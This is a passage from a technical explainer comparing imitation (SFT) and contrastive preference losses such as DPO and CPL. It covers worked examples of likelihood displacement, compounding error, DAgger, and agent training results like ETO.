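| Reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 1.43 |

Policies A and B both make the preferred response six times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.5 times under the reference. A does this by making the preferred response more likely, while B makes both responses less likely.

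### Changes that leave the loss the same

Hejna and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and list $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for every state-action pair in one long vector. Each comparison $i$ then has a *comparison vector* $x_i$ of the same length. Its entry is $\gamma^t$ for a pair at step $t$ of the preferred segment, $-\gamma^t$ for a pair at step $t$ of the rejected segment, and 0 for everything else. The CPL loss becomes

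$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\sum_i \log \text{logistic}\big(\alpha\, x_i^\top \log \pi\big)$$

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the comparison vectors. Adding any vector $u$ with $Xu = 0$ to $\log \pi$ leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. These vectors form the *null space* of $X$. DPO has the same null space because it only subtracts fixed reference values from the log-probabilities.

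In the three-response example, $X$ has the single row $(1, -1, 0)$, and its null space contains $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. Policy B's first two log-probabilities are each 0.92 lower than policy A's, and its third is 0.88 higher.

Probabilities must still sum to 1, which rules out some of these changes. But if a state has an action that appears in no comparison, that action can gain whatever probability the others lose. Hejna and colleagues use this to construct policies with the lowest possible loss whose most likely action never appears in the data.

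A policy over ten states with five actions each has 50 log-probabilities. Probabilities must sum to 1 in each state, which removes ten degrees of freedom, and 20 comparisons remove at most 20 more. That leaves at least 20 independent ways to change the policy without changing the loss. In a real robot or language model, state-action pairs far outnumber comparisons, so the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. A neural network can't adjust each log-probability separately, so which solution it reaches depends on its architecture and starting point.

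SFT also leaves the policy undetermined in states that no preferred segment visits. In the states it does cover, though, its optimum is unique.

### Down-weighting the rejected segment

Hejna and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \lambda\,\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big)\right]$$

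If both segments' summed log-probabilities rise by $\delta$, the plain CPL margin stays the same, but the margin with $\lambda$ rises by $\alpha(1-\lambda)\delta$. Among policies with the same plain CPL margins, the loss with $\lambda$ is therefore lower for those that make the recorded behaviour more likely.

In an example from the CPL paper, two actions win equally often against each other and a third never appears in the data. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both have a CPL loss of 0.69 per comparison. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses are 0.88 and 1.43, so training favours the first policy, which only chooses actions that appear in the data.

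Hejna and colleagues only consider values strictly between 0 and 1, but the endpoints help to explain what $\lambda$ does. At $\lambda = 1$ the loss is plain CPL. At $\lambda = 0$ the rejected segment disappears, leaving

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{-\alpha S^+}\Big), \qquad S^+ = \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)$$

With no discount, the gradient of this loss is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\alpha/(1 + e^{\alpha S^+})$. For discrete actions $S^+$ is never positive, so the multiplier falls from near $\alpha$ for unlikely segments towards $\alpha/2$ as a segment becomes certain. It varies by at most a factor of two, so SFT and CPL are almost the two ends of one scale.

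In the 10% example with Bradley-Terry labels and a reward gap of 2, the optima at $\alpha = 1$ are:

| Training method | Good action |
|---|---|
| SFT on preferred segments | 17% |
| CPL, $\lambda = 0$ | 23% |
| CPL, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 37% |
| CPL, $\lambda = 1$ | 88% |

Every action in this example is compared, so down-weighting only does harm, by bringing back the 810 pairs of bad actions that cancel in plain CPL. Lowering $\lambda$ makes sense when the danger of unrecorded actions outweighs the loss of contrast, but you can't tell from the comparisons alone when that is.

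In the robot-arm experiments, Hejna and colleagues also tried adding a separate behaviour-cloning term and measuring change from a cloned reference policy, but found that down-weighting worked best. On Drawer Open, CPL did well at every value of $\lambda$ they tried, and they report that more tuning would have improved its results.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) defines *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the log-probability of preferred responses while training reduces the preference loss. It adds that this isn't necessarily a problem, as the 10% example shows.

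DPO at $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of the good action from 10% to 45%. The average log-probability of the preferred responses still drops by 0.16, because most of them are bad actions that beat other bad actions, and their probability has to fall. A policy trained with $\beta = 4$ takes the good action only 15% of the time, but its average log-probability on the preferred responses rises by 0.02. Ranking the two policies by the likelihood of the preferred responses would therefore put the worse one first.

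Displacement is harmful when the probability goes somewhere worse. If every response had its own logit, a DPO step on one pair would always raise the preferred response's probability. Shared parameters can reverse this. Suppose each response $y$ has a vector of features $\phi(y)$ and its logit is the product of those features with the parameters. A small DPO step on one pair changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to

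$$\big(\phi(y^+) - \bar\phi\big)\cdot\big(\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-)\big)$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the features over the policy's own responses. The left factor is the direction that would make the preferred response more likely, and the right one is the direction in which DPO moves the parameters. If they point in opposing directions, the preferred response loses probability.

In an invented example, a user asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The annotator prefers "Probably not" to "No", and the model could also answer "Yes". Each answer has its own parameter, and all three share one for how negative the answer is, with values of 2 for "Probably not", 3 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". These are the probabilities before and after one step with a learning rate of 1:

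| | "Probably not" (preferred) | "No" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| SFT | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| DPO plus half the SFT gradient | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

DPO meets its objective, raising the preferred answer from five to 22 times as likely as the rejected one. But because the rejected answer is the more negative of the two, training also lowers the shared parameter, which makes "Yes" more likely. SFT removes "Yes" but makes the rejected answer more common. Combining the DPO and SFT gradients works better than using either alone.

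*Unintentional Unalignment* found the same pattern in real language models trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) notes that pairs of similar responses are common in datasets such as UltraFeedback, and cites several earlier papers that attribute displacement to this similarity, including Pal et al. (2024). Its own measurements show that preferred responses lose probability on test prompts as well as on training examples.

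### Where the probability goes

Ren identifies a second mechanism, the *squeezing effect*, and attributes it to improperly applied gradient ascent, meaning training that lowers a response's probability. In a policy with one logit per token, lowering the log-probability of a rejected token raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gains the most.

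Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last is the rejected one. One training step to lower the rejected token's probability, with a learning rate of 1, changes them to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token loses only about 0.008, so most of the leading token's gain of 0.10 comes from the two tokens that no annotator rejected.

The upward push on the preferred token cancels this side effect at the first token where the two responses differ, because both tokens follow the same text there. After that, the contexts differ, and every remaining token in the rejected response gets a downward push with nothing to balance it. Because the contexts are similar and the network shares parameters between them, some of the effect carries over to the preferred response.

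The downward push also remains strong when a response is already unlikely. Its effect on the rejected token's logit is proportional to one minus that token's probability, so it is close to its maximum when the probability is 1%. The push weakens only as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows. This is a particular risk with offline data, where another model may have written the rejected response.

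Yin and colleagues looked for these effects in three coding models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on 2,500 examples for correctness and for efficiency. Every 100 updates, they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. SFT steadily raised the log-probability of the preferred responses. DPO lowered it for every kind of response they tracked, with the largest falls for the rejected responses and others like them, and the probability moved to the model's most likely output.

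Whether that output is good depends on the model. Yin and colleagues argue that squeezing can help with efficiency, because the model's most probable solution may be faster than the recorded one, but not with correctness, because the recorded solution already passes the tests. If the model's most probable output were bad, squeezing would reinforce it.

The more recent measurements suggest that displacement is common and can persist on new prompts, but it isn't inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an analysis which concludes that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the preferred response, because the expected log-ratio between the trained and reference policies amounts to a KL divergence. The average log-ratio is indeed never positive over the *reference policy's own* responses. But annotators select the preferred responses,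 so these aren't a random sample from the reference policy, and their likelihood can rise, as in the 10% example with $\beta = 4$.

### Pairs that DPO abandons too early

DPO can also stop learning from a pair before the policy ranks it correctly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this *premature satisfaction*. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability 3 lower than the rejected one, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. The rejected response is still more probable under the policy, but the gap has narrowed by 2 relative to the reference, so at $\beta = 1$ the pair's weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

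On UltraFeedback, even a reference model that had already had preference training favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. In one run, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO assigned the preferred response a higher likelihood than the rejected one in only 55.9% of held-out pairs. Yuan and colleagues' fix, HyPO, sets the reference model's margin to zero whenever it is negative, and this raised the figure to 60.4%.

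These percentages probably overstate how often the models are wrong. They are based on the total log-probability of each response, which tends to be lower for longer responses, so a model can assign the rejected response a higher probability just because it is shorter. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the fix may amplify label noise, since the reference policy sometimes ranks a pair correctly when the annotator does not.

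### Cloning before preference training

The most common precaution is to run SFT first and use the result as both the starting point and the reference policy for DPO:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \arg\min_\pi \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi), \qquad \text{then minimise } \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) \text{ starting from } \pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Running SFT first makes good responses likely before the contrastive loss starts to push anything down. If probability then moves to the most likely output, that output is more likely to be one the developer wants. But SFT doesn't remove the ambiguity in the loss. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the preferred responses still lost probability when DPO followed SFT.

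Using a low learning rate for DPO after SFT limits the damage. Feng and Yang varied DPO's learning rate after nine epochs of SFT on their question-matching task. The smallest rate did slightly better than the others, which they take as a sign that DPO there refines an already strong model.

With robots, Hejna and colleagues found that cloning all the compared segments before applying CPL improved the results in some cases and made them worse in others. They suggest that cloning helps when unrecorded actions are dangerous and the policy should stay close to the data. Cloning may have hurt the results in other cases because it took up 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps with position observations, which left less time to learn from preferences, and because CPL then had to undo some of what the policy had just learned from the rejected segments.

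### Adding an imitation term to the loss

A developer can also keep imitation active throughout preference training by adding the SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \kappa\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

Papers usually write the weight as $\lambda$, but this section uses $\kappa$ to avoid confusion with CPL's $\lambda$. For each pair, the log-probability of the preferred response has a coefficient of $\beta w_\theta + \kappa$, while that of the rejected response keeps its coefficient of $-\beta w_\theta$. As the margin grows, $w_\theta$ shrinks towards zero and $\kappa$ stays the same, so imitation has more influence late in training. The combined loss reaches zero only when the preferred response has all the probability. With this term, policy A in the three-response example has a lower loss than policy B for any positive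 $\kappa$.

The cost is that the imitation term brings back the limits of SFT. These are the optima in the 10% example with $\beta = 1$:

| Weight of the SFT term, $\kappa$ | Good action, labels with Bradley-Terry noise | Good action, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO alone) | 45% | tends to 100% |
| 0.03 | 38% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 20% | 24% |

Even a weight of 0.03 has a large effect here, because the SFT term trains the model to imitate the preferred action even in the many pairs where both actions are bad. The harm would be smaller with better recordings.

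Yuan and colleagues tested SFT-term weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1%, but the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%. HyPO did better on all three measures, with 28.8%, 28.5% and 60.4%. Because the researchers chose the weight by its AlpacaEval score, the small gain from the SFT term may be slightly inflated.

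The weight of 0.03 doesn't transfer easily to other settings. Yuan and colleagues stopped at a weight of 0.5 because that made the two loss terms about equal at the start of training. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, so the SFT loss must have been about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token but far too low as a total for a response of several hundred tokens, so their code probably averages over tokens. If so, a weight of 0.03 on a 200-token response adds only 0.00015 to each token's coefficient. DPO's coefficient starts at $\beta/2$, which is 0.005 or 0.05 for the two values of $\beta$ in their search, so the best setting was nearly pure DPO.

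Other developers give imitation much more weight. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a weight of 0.5 on the SFT term, to keep the preferred response likely during preference training. Its version of DPO divides each log-probability by the response's length and uses $\beta = 0.5$, so the preference term's coefficient starts at 0.25. If the SFT term also averages over tokens, it influences the preferred response more than the preference term does from the first step.

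*GroupDPO* (2026) reports results for DPO with an imitation weight of 1, using the highest-reward sample for each prompt as the preferred response and the lowest-reward one as the rejected response. It also trained the same models with RFT, which imitates high-reward samples and has no rejected ones. These are scores on two years of the AIME mathematics competition at the end of training:

| Model and test | RFT | DPO with an imitation term |
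|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 30.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B, AIME 2025 | 15.8 | 22.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, AIME 2025 | 23.7 | 35.8 |

Keeping the rejected responses clearly helped, even with a full-strength imitation term. AIME has only 30 questions a year, but the gap is at least 6 points in all four comparisons.

#### Combining the losses from the start

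ORPO, by Hong and colleagues, drops both the reference policy and the separate SFT stage. Let $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, and let its odds be $P_\theta/(1-P_\theta)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \omega \log \text{logistic}\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

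where $\omega$ sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose the geometric means are 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one. With $\omega = 0.1$, the coefficients on their average log-probabilities are 1.08 and −0.07. At this setting ORPO is mostly SFT, with a weak push against the rejected response. The push is meant to stop rejected responses from becoming more likely along with the preferred ones, as they did when Hong and colleagues used SFT alone.

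Yin and colleagues let the balance change during training. Their Adaptive Preference Optimization uses

$$\mathcal{L} = p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities that the policy currently gives the response. If the mean is 0.3, SFT has 70% of the weight. As the policy learns to produce the response, the emphasis shifts to DPO. In their probes, this raised the preferred responses' probability on both tasks and quickly lowered that of the rejected ones. On the efficiency task, it also made solutions faster than the preferred one more likely than SFT did. The schedule is the reverse of a fixed $\kappa$, under which DPO fades and imitation remains. If DPO starts to displace the preferred response, though, $p$ falls and imitation regains some of its weight.

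### Safe and unsafe trajectories

Robot control offers a stronger test, because a policy that drifts can fail completely. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that earns high rewards but often breaks safety limits, and try to make it safer while keeping its skills. They use 100 safe trajectories with high rewards and 20 unsafe ones for each task. These aren't matched pairs, so the method creates a comparison at each recorded state by sampling another action from the current policy. It labels the recorded action as preferred if the trajectory is safe, and the sampled action as preferred if it is unsafe.

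Write $\Delta$ for DPO's difference in log-ratios between the preferred action $a^+$ and the rejected action $a^-$. The loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}(\theta) = &-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+)\sim\text{safe},\; a^-\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\text{logistic}(\beta\Delta) + \kappa\log\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)\big] \\ &-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^-)\sim\text{unsafe},\; a^+\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\text{logistic}(\beta\Delta)\big]\end{aligned}$$

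Only the safe actions have an imitation term. For small $\beta\Delta$, the calculation that linked online DPO to SFT also applies here and gives a coefficient of about $\kappa + \beta/2$ on the safe actions and $-\beta/2$ on the unsafe ones. Verma and colleagues got good results with $\kappa$ between 1 and 1.6 and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2. At those settings, the method mainly imitates safe behaviour and pushes gently away from unsafe behaviour.

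They tested it on 12 simulated control tasks. A normalised cost below 1 counts as safe, and the averages here are simple means over the tasks:

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 of 12 |
| Cloning the safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 of 12 |
| Preference training without an imitation term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 of 12 |

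PREFINE had the highest average reward and the lowest average cost of the three trained policies. Verma and colleagues say it keeps the original policy's performance, but this somewhat overstates the result, since average reward fell by about a quarter. On the Hopper task, reward fell from 0.93 to 0.66.

Verma and colleagues also removed the imitation term from PREFINE itself. This lowered the policy's cost, but its return dropped sharply within the first 10,000 steps. The drop is expected from the coefficients. Without $\kappa$, the upward push on safe actions and the downward push on unsafe ones are about equally strong, and a loss with equal weights may have no minimum when actions are continuous. The drift also damages the training data, because the policy supplies one of the two actions in every comparison. Some labels are wrong from the start, since, as they acknowledge, a sampled action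 isn't always worse than a safe recorded one or better than an unsafe one.

The comparison with cloning is harder to interpret because PREFINE and the preference-only baseline both started from the high-reward policy, but Verma and colleagues don't say that the cloned policy did. Some of PREFINE's advantage may therefore come from its starting point. Even so, the cloned policy exceeded the safety limit on half the tasks after copying only safe trajectories.

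## Errors that build up when the policy acts on its own

A likely reason for the cloned policy's unsafe behaviour in the PREFINE experiments is that copying teaches a policy what to do only in states like those in the recordings. When the policy acts on its own, its actions determine which states it reaches next. A small mistake can take it to a state the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

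### How one slip becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ departs from the demonstrator $\pi_E$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

$$C(\hat\pi) \leq C(\pi_E) + H^2\epsilon$$

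where $C$ is the expected total cost. The chance of at least one slip along the demonstrator's path is at most $H\epsilon$, and a slip can spoil at most $H$ steps, so the expected extra cost is at most the product.

For example, a policy might make one mistake in every thousand steps. The mistake wastes only one step if the policy recovers immediately, but it wastes every later step as well if the policy never recovers.

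| Steps in the task | Wasted steps, no recovery | Wasted steps, instant recovery | Bound, $H^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 4.1 |
| 250 | 28.9 | 0.25 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

When a run grows from 64 steps to 250, about four times as long, a policy that can't recover from errors wastes 14 times as many steps. A test on held-out recordings would give this policy the same accuracy, 99.9%, as one that can recover, because those recordings contain only states that the demonstrator reached.

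### Labelling the learner's own states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The developer trains a policy on demonstrations, runs it, and asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached. The developer then adds those answers to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. After several rounds, the data include the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to and show how to recover from them.

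DAgger's guarantee replaces $H^2\epsilon$ with $uH\epsilon$, plus a constant. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate of the best available policy on all the states collected. If the expert can always limit the added loss to 5, the main term for a 250-step task with $\epsilon = 0.001$ is 1.25 instead of 62.5. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the guarantee is no better than before. The new $\epsilon$ may also be higher than the old one, because the policy has to learn the right action in a wider range of states.

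Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. More laps from a human driver didn't reduce the cloned policy's falls, since the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policies also got stuck during training and learned to get out.

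The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program used its guess at the previous letter to help read the next one. Cloning identified 83.6% of letters correctly and DAgger 85.5%. Earlier guesses affected only a small part of the input, so a mistake had a limited effect.

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any state, and developers with preference data often don't have one. The nearest equivalent is to run the policy and have annotators compare the new segments of behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots. Both methods require collecting new data, so neither works in the offline setting.

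### When cloning avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic penalty isn't inevitable for cloning with the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. The argument is short when the demonstrator and all the candidate policies are deterministic. A candidate that contradicts even one recorded action gives that action a probability of zero and has an infinite loss, so training keeps only candidates that match all $n$ recordings. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs passes this test with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the set $\Pi$ of candidates is finite, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate that passes has

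$$p \leq \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The clone and the demonstrator behave identically until their first disagreement. If they disagree in at most a fraction $p$ of runs, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the clone's average reward is at most $pR$ below the demonstrator's.

With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is at most 1.7%, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the bound on the loss doesn't depend on the length of the task. If every step can earn 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length.

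This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. But longer recordings contain more examples. If the same policy applies at every step, a fixed number of recordings limits the chance of a mistake during a run, so the error rate per step falls as the task gets longer.

The result holds only if the recordings are complete runs by the demonstrator and the candidates include a policy that behaves as the demonstrator does. Neither the total reward nor the complexity of the set of candidates may grow with the length of the task. Using a separate policy for each step would violate the complexity condition, because $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $H$. With a reward at every step, the quadratic penalty would then return. The result extends to demonstrators who act randomly, but the error then generally shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$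 instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice.

Foster and colleagues show that, under these conditions, interactive methods such as DAgger can't do better in general without further assumptions about the policies. The racing game probably doesn't meet these conditions, because the learner was a linear rule that turned pixel colours into a steering angle, and such a rule is unlikely to reproduce a human driver exactly.

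### Do preferred segments meet the conditions?

Preferred chatbot responses come fairly close. They are complete, and the state includes every earlier token, so for any distribution of responses there is a policy that can reproduce it, even if several models wrote the responses. A large network can approximate that policy.

The robot segments in Hejna and colleagues' experiments were 64 steps long and came from 250-step episodes, with many beginning partway through. Even a perfect imitation guarantee for such segments would cover only 64 steps from a typical recorded starting point, so it would give little information about where the policy ends up after acting on its own for 250 steps.

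Mixed behaviour policies cause another problem if the network outputs a single action, as it did in those experiments. Suppose half the winning segments pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A single-action policy can't reproduce that split, and the action with the smallest average squared distance to both is to drive straight into the obstacle. Squared distance is a form of log loss, so the choice of loss doesn't help.

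Selection also favours good luck as well as good actions, so the winners can show a mix of behaviour and results that no policy would produce. Suppose half the recorded robots take a safe path and score 1. The others cross a patch of ice, where half arrive early and score 2 and half fall and score 0. An annotator compares random pairs and picks the higher score, choosing at random when the scores are equal. Half the winners crossed the ice, but only 6% of the winners fell. A policy that copies their actions perfectly will cross the ice half the time and fall 25% of the time.

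Even if every condition holds, the clone is only guaranteed to do about as well as the data it copies. In the 10% example, a perfect clone of the winners takes the good action only 19% of the time.

One advantage of mixed recordings over expert demonstrations is that they contain mistakes and recoveries. Hejna and colleagues' recordings included random noise in the actions, so the arm was often slightly off course and had to correct itself. Whether SFT learns from these corrections depends on how the annotator judges them. A robot that starts a segment off course and returns by the best route has zero regret, so under the regret model the annotator will often prefer that segment. Under partial return, the annotator will tend to prefer a segment in which the robot is already at the goal and collecting rewards, and SFT will discard the recovery.

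### What rejected segments can and cannot fix

Training on the mistakes recorded in rejected segments can reduce how many the policy makes. SFT copies the mistakes in preferred segments, while a contrastive loss can unlearn them if they are more common in rejected segments. But the trained policy may make mistakes that the behaviour policy never made, and an offline dataset doesn't label those as bad.

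Suppose an agent has three options in some state. Option A works, B is the mistake the agent usually makes, and C is a mistake that an older policy made in the recordings. The table shows one training step with a learning rate of 1, DPO at $\beta = 1$ and a separate logit for each option. The SFT step is halved so that all three methods push A up with the same coefficient.

| Training step | A (works) | B (agent's mistake) | C (recorded mistake) |
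|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| SFT on A | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| DPO, A preferred to C | 51% | 48% | 0.5% |
| DPO, A preferred to B | 63% | 36% | 1% |

Training on the preferred behaviour A paired with the recorded mistake works slightly worse than imitating A alone, because it lowers the probability of something the agent hardly ever does. It works much better to pair A with the agent's own mistake, but an offline dataset contains that pair only if an earlier policy happened to make the same mistake.

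Contrastive training can also move a policy away from the recorded states faster. In the earlier calculation for continuous actions, SFT moved each action a distance $\delta$ from the recorded average and CPL moved it $3\delta$. If these offsets add up over time, after ten steps the SFT policy is $10\delta$ from the average recorded path and the CPL policy is $30\delta$ from it. The larger shift is an improvement if its direction stays right, but the comparisons provide less evidence about the direction as the policy moves further from the recorded states. Value functions don't remove this problem, because an offline method has to estimate them from the same recordings.

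### Agents that learn from their own failures

How much this matters for language models depends on whether they can recover. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a model writing a response can only add tokens. The usual argument for interactive training, that the learner finds out how to recover from its mistakes, therefore doesn't obviously apply unless the model can backtrack. A model that reasons at length can backtrack to some extent by writing that its last step was wrong. An *agent*, a language model that acts step by step on a website or in another environment, can often go back more directly, for example by returning to the search page.

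*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of imitation and contrastive training for agents in three text-based environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that matches a description, in ScienceWorld it carries out school science experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household chores. The expert trajectories averaged 5 turns in WebShop, 14 in ScienceWorld and 10 in ALFWorld.

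Their method, Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), starts with SFT on expert trajectories. The agent then attempts each training task once, and the environment scores the attempt. The researchers pair the attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task, label the higher-scoring one as preferred, and discard the pair if the scores are equal. They train on the pairs with DPO and, in two of the three environments, repeat the process once.

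They compared ETO with PPO and with a form of RFT that adds the agent's own successful attempts to the expert data and runs SFT again. "Best of 10" means the SFT agent tries each test task ten times and only its highest score counts. All methods start from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the scores are average rewards out of 100. "New" tasks differ in important ways from the training tasks, such as boiling lead instead of water. The last column is a simple average of the other five.

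| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 62.1 |
| SFT, best of 10 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 63.8 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 | 45.3 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 69.4 |

ETO did best on every test, even compared with an SFT agent given ten tries. Its largest gain over SFT, 12 points, was on the new ScienceWorld tasks, where two other base models gained 10 to 11 points. These are small models from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do, but the comparison between training methods is still useful.

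RFT and ETO both learn from fresh attempts, but only ETO learns from failures. RFT gained 1.6 points on average and ETO gained 7.3, which suggests that learning from failures produced most of ETO's improvement. The best-of-10 results help explain why RFT gained so little. If the best of ten attempts is only slightly better than a single one, the agent has little new to learn from its successes. The comparison isn't fully controlled, however, because ETO also trained for a second round in WebShop and ScienceWorld.

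#### Why fresh failures are useful

A short calculation shows what the agent's own failures contribute. Suppose each attempt $\sigma$ is a random sample from the policy $\pi_\theta$ and either succeeds or fails, and let $q$ be the probability of failure. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, q = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathbb{1}[\sigma \text{ fails}]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\sigma)\Big]$$

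At the start of a round, every pair has a weight of 1/2 in the DPO gradient, so the terms that lower the probability of failed attempts move the parameters, on average, in the direction $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta\, q$, which reduces the failure rate fastest. Failures recorded from another policy don't give this direction, because their average reflects how often *that* policy fails. The agent's own failures also gradually stop giving it during a round, as the policy moves away from the one that produced them.

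The filter is also essential. If the researchers had treated every attempt as rejected, including the successes, the updates that make rejected attempts less likely would have averaged to zero at the start of the round, leaving only imitation of the expert. The same cancellation made online DPO resemble SFT, and Swamy and colleagues prove a version of it for SPIN, which always prefers the demonstration to the model's own sample.

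#### Where ETO stops working

Performance in WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and declined after the third. In ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds left the agent worse than the SFT agent. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories.

Comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories also failed. The agent followed the expert up to some step and then chose its own next action, which the researchers judged by the final reward. With the usual settings, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, about the same as SFT. Song and colleagues blame inaccurate estimates of how good each action was. Each comparison also starts from a state that the expert reached, so the agent isn't trained on the states its own mistakes lead to.

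The researchers acknowledge that whole-trajectory comparisons have the usual weakness of contrastive losses on long segments. If an agent goes wrong on the eleventh turn, DPO can also lower the probability of the ten good turns before it.

The clearest evidence for imitation comes from a WebShop test that used no expert data. The untrained model scored 17.9. Training it with ETO on pairs of its own better and worse attempts lowered the score to 12.5, while RFT, which copies only the good attempts, raised it to 48.4. Running ETO after RFT raised it further to 51.2. An agent that rarely succeeds seems to learn much more from copying its few good attempts than from contrasting bad attempts with slightly better ones.

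### Fresh samples or negative examples

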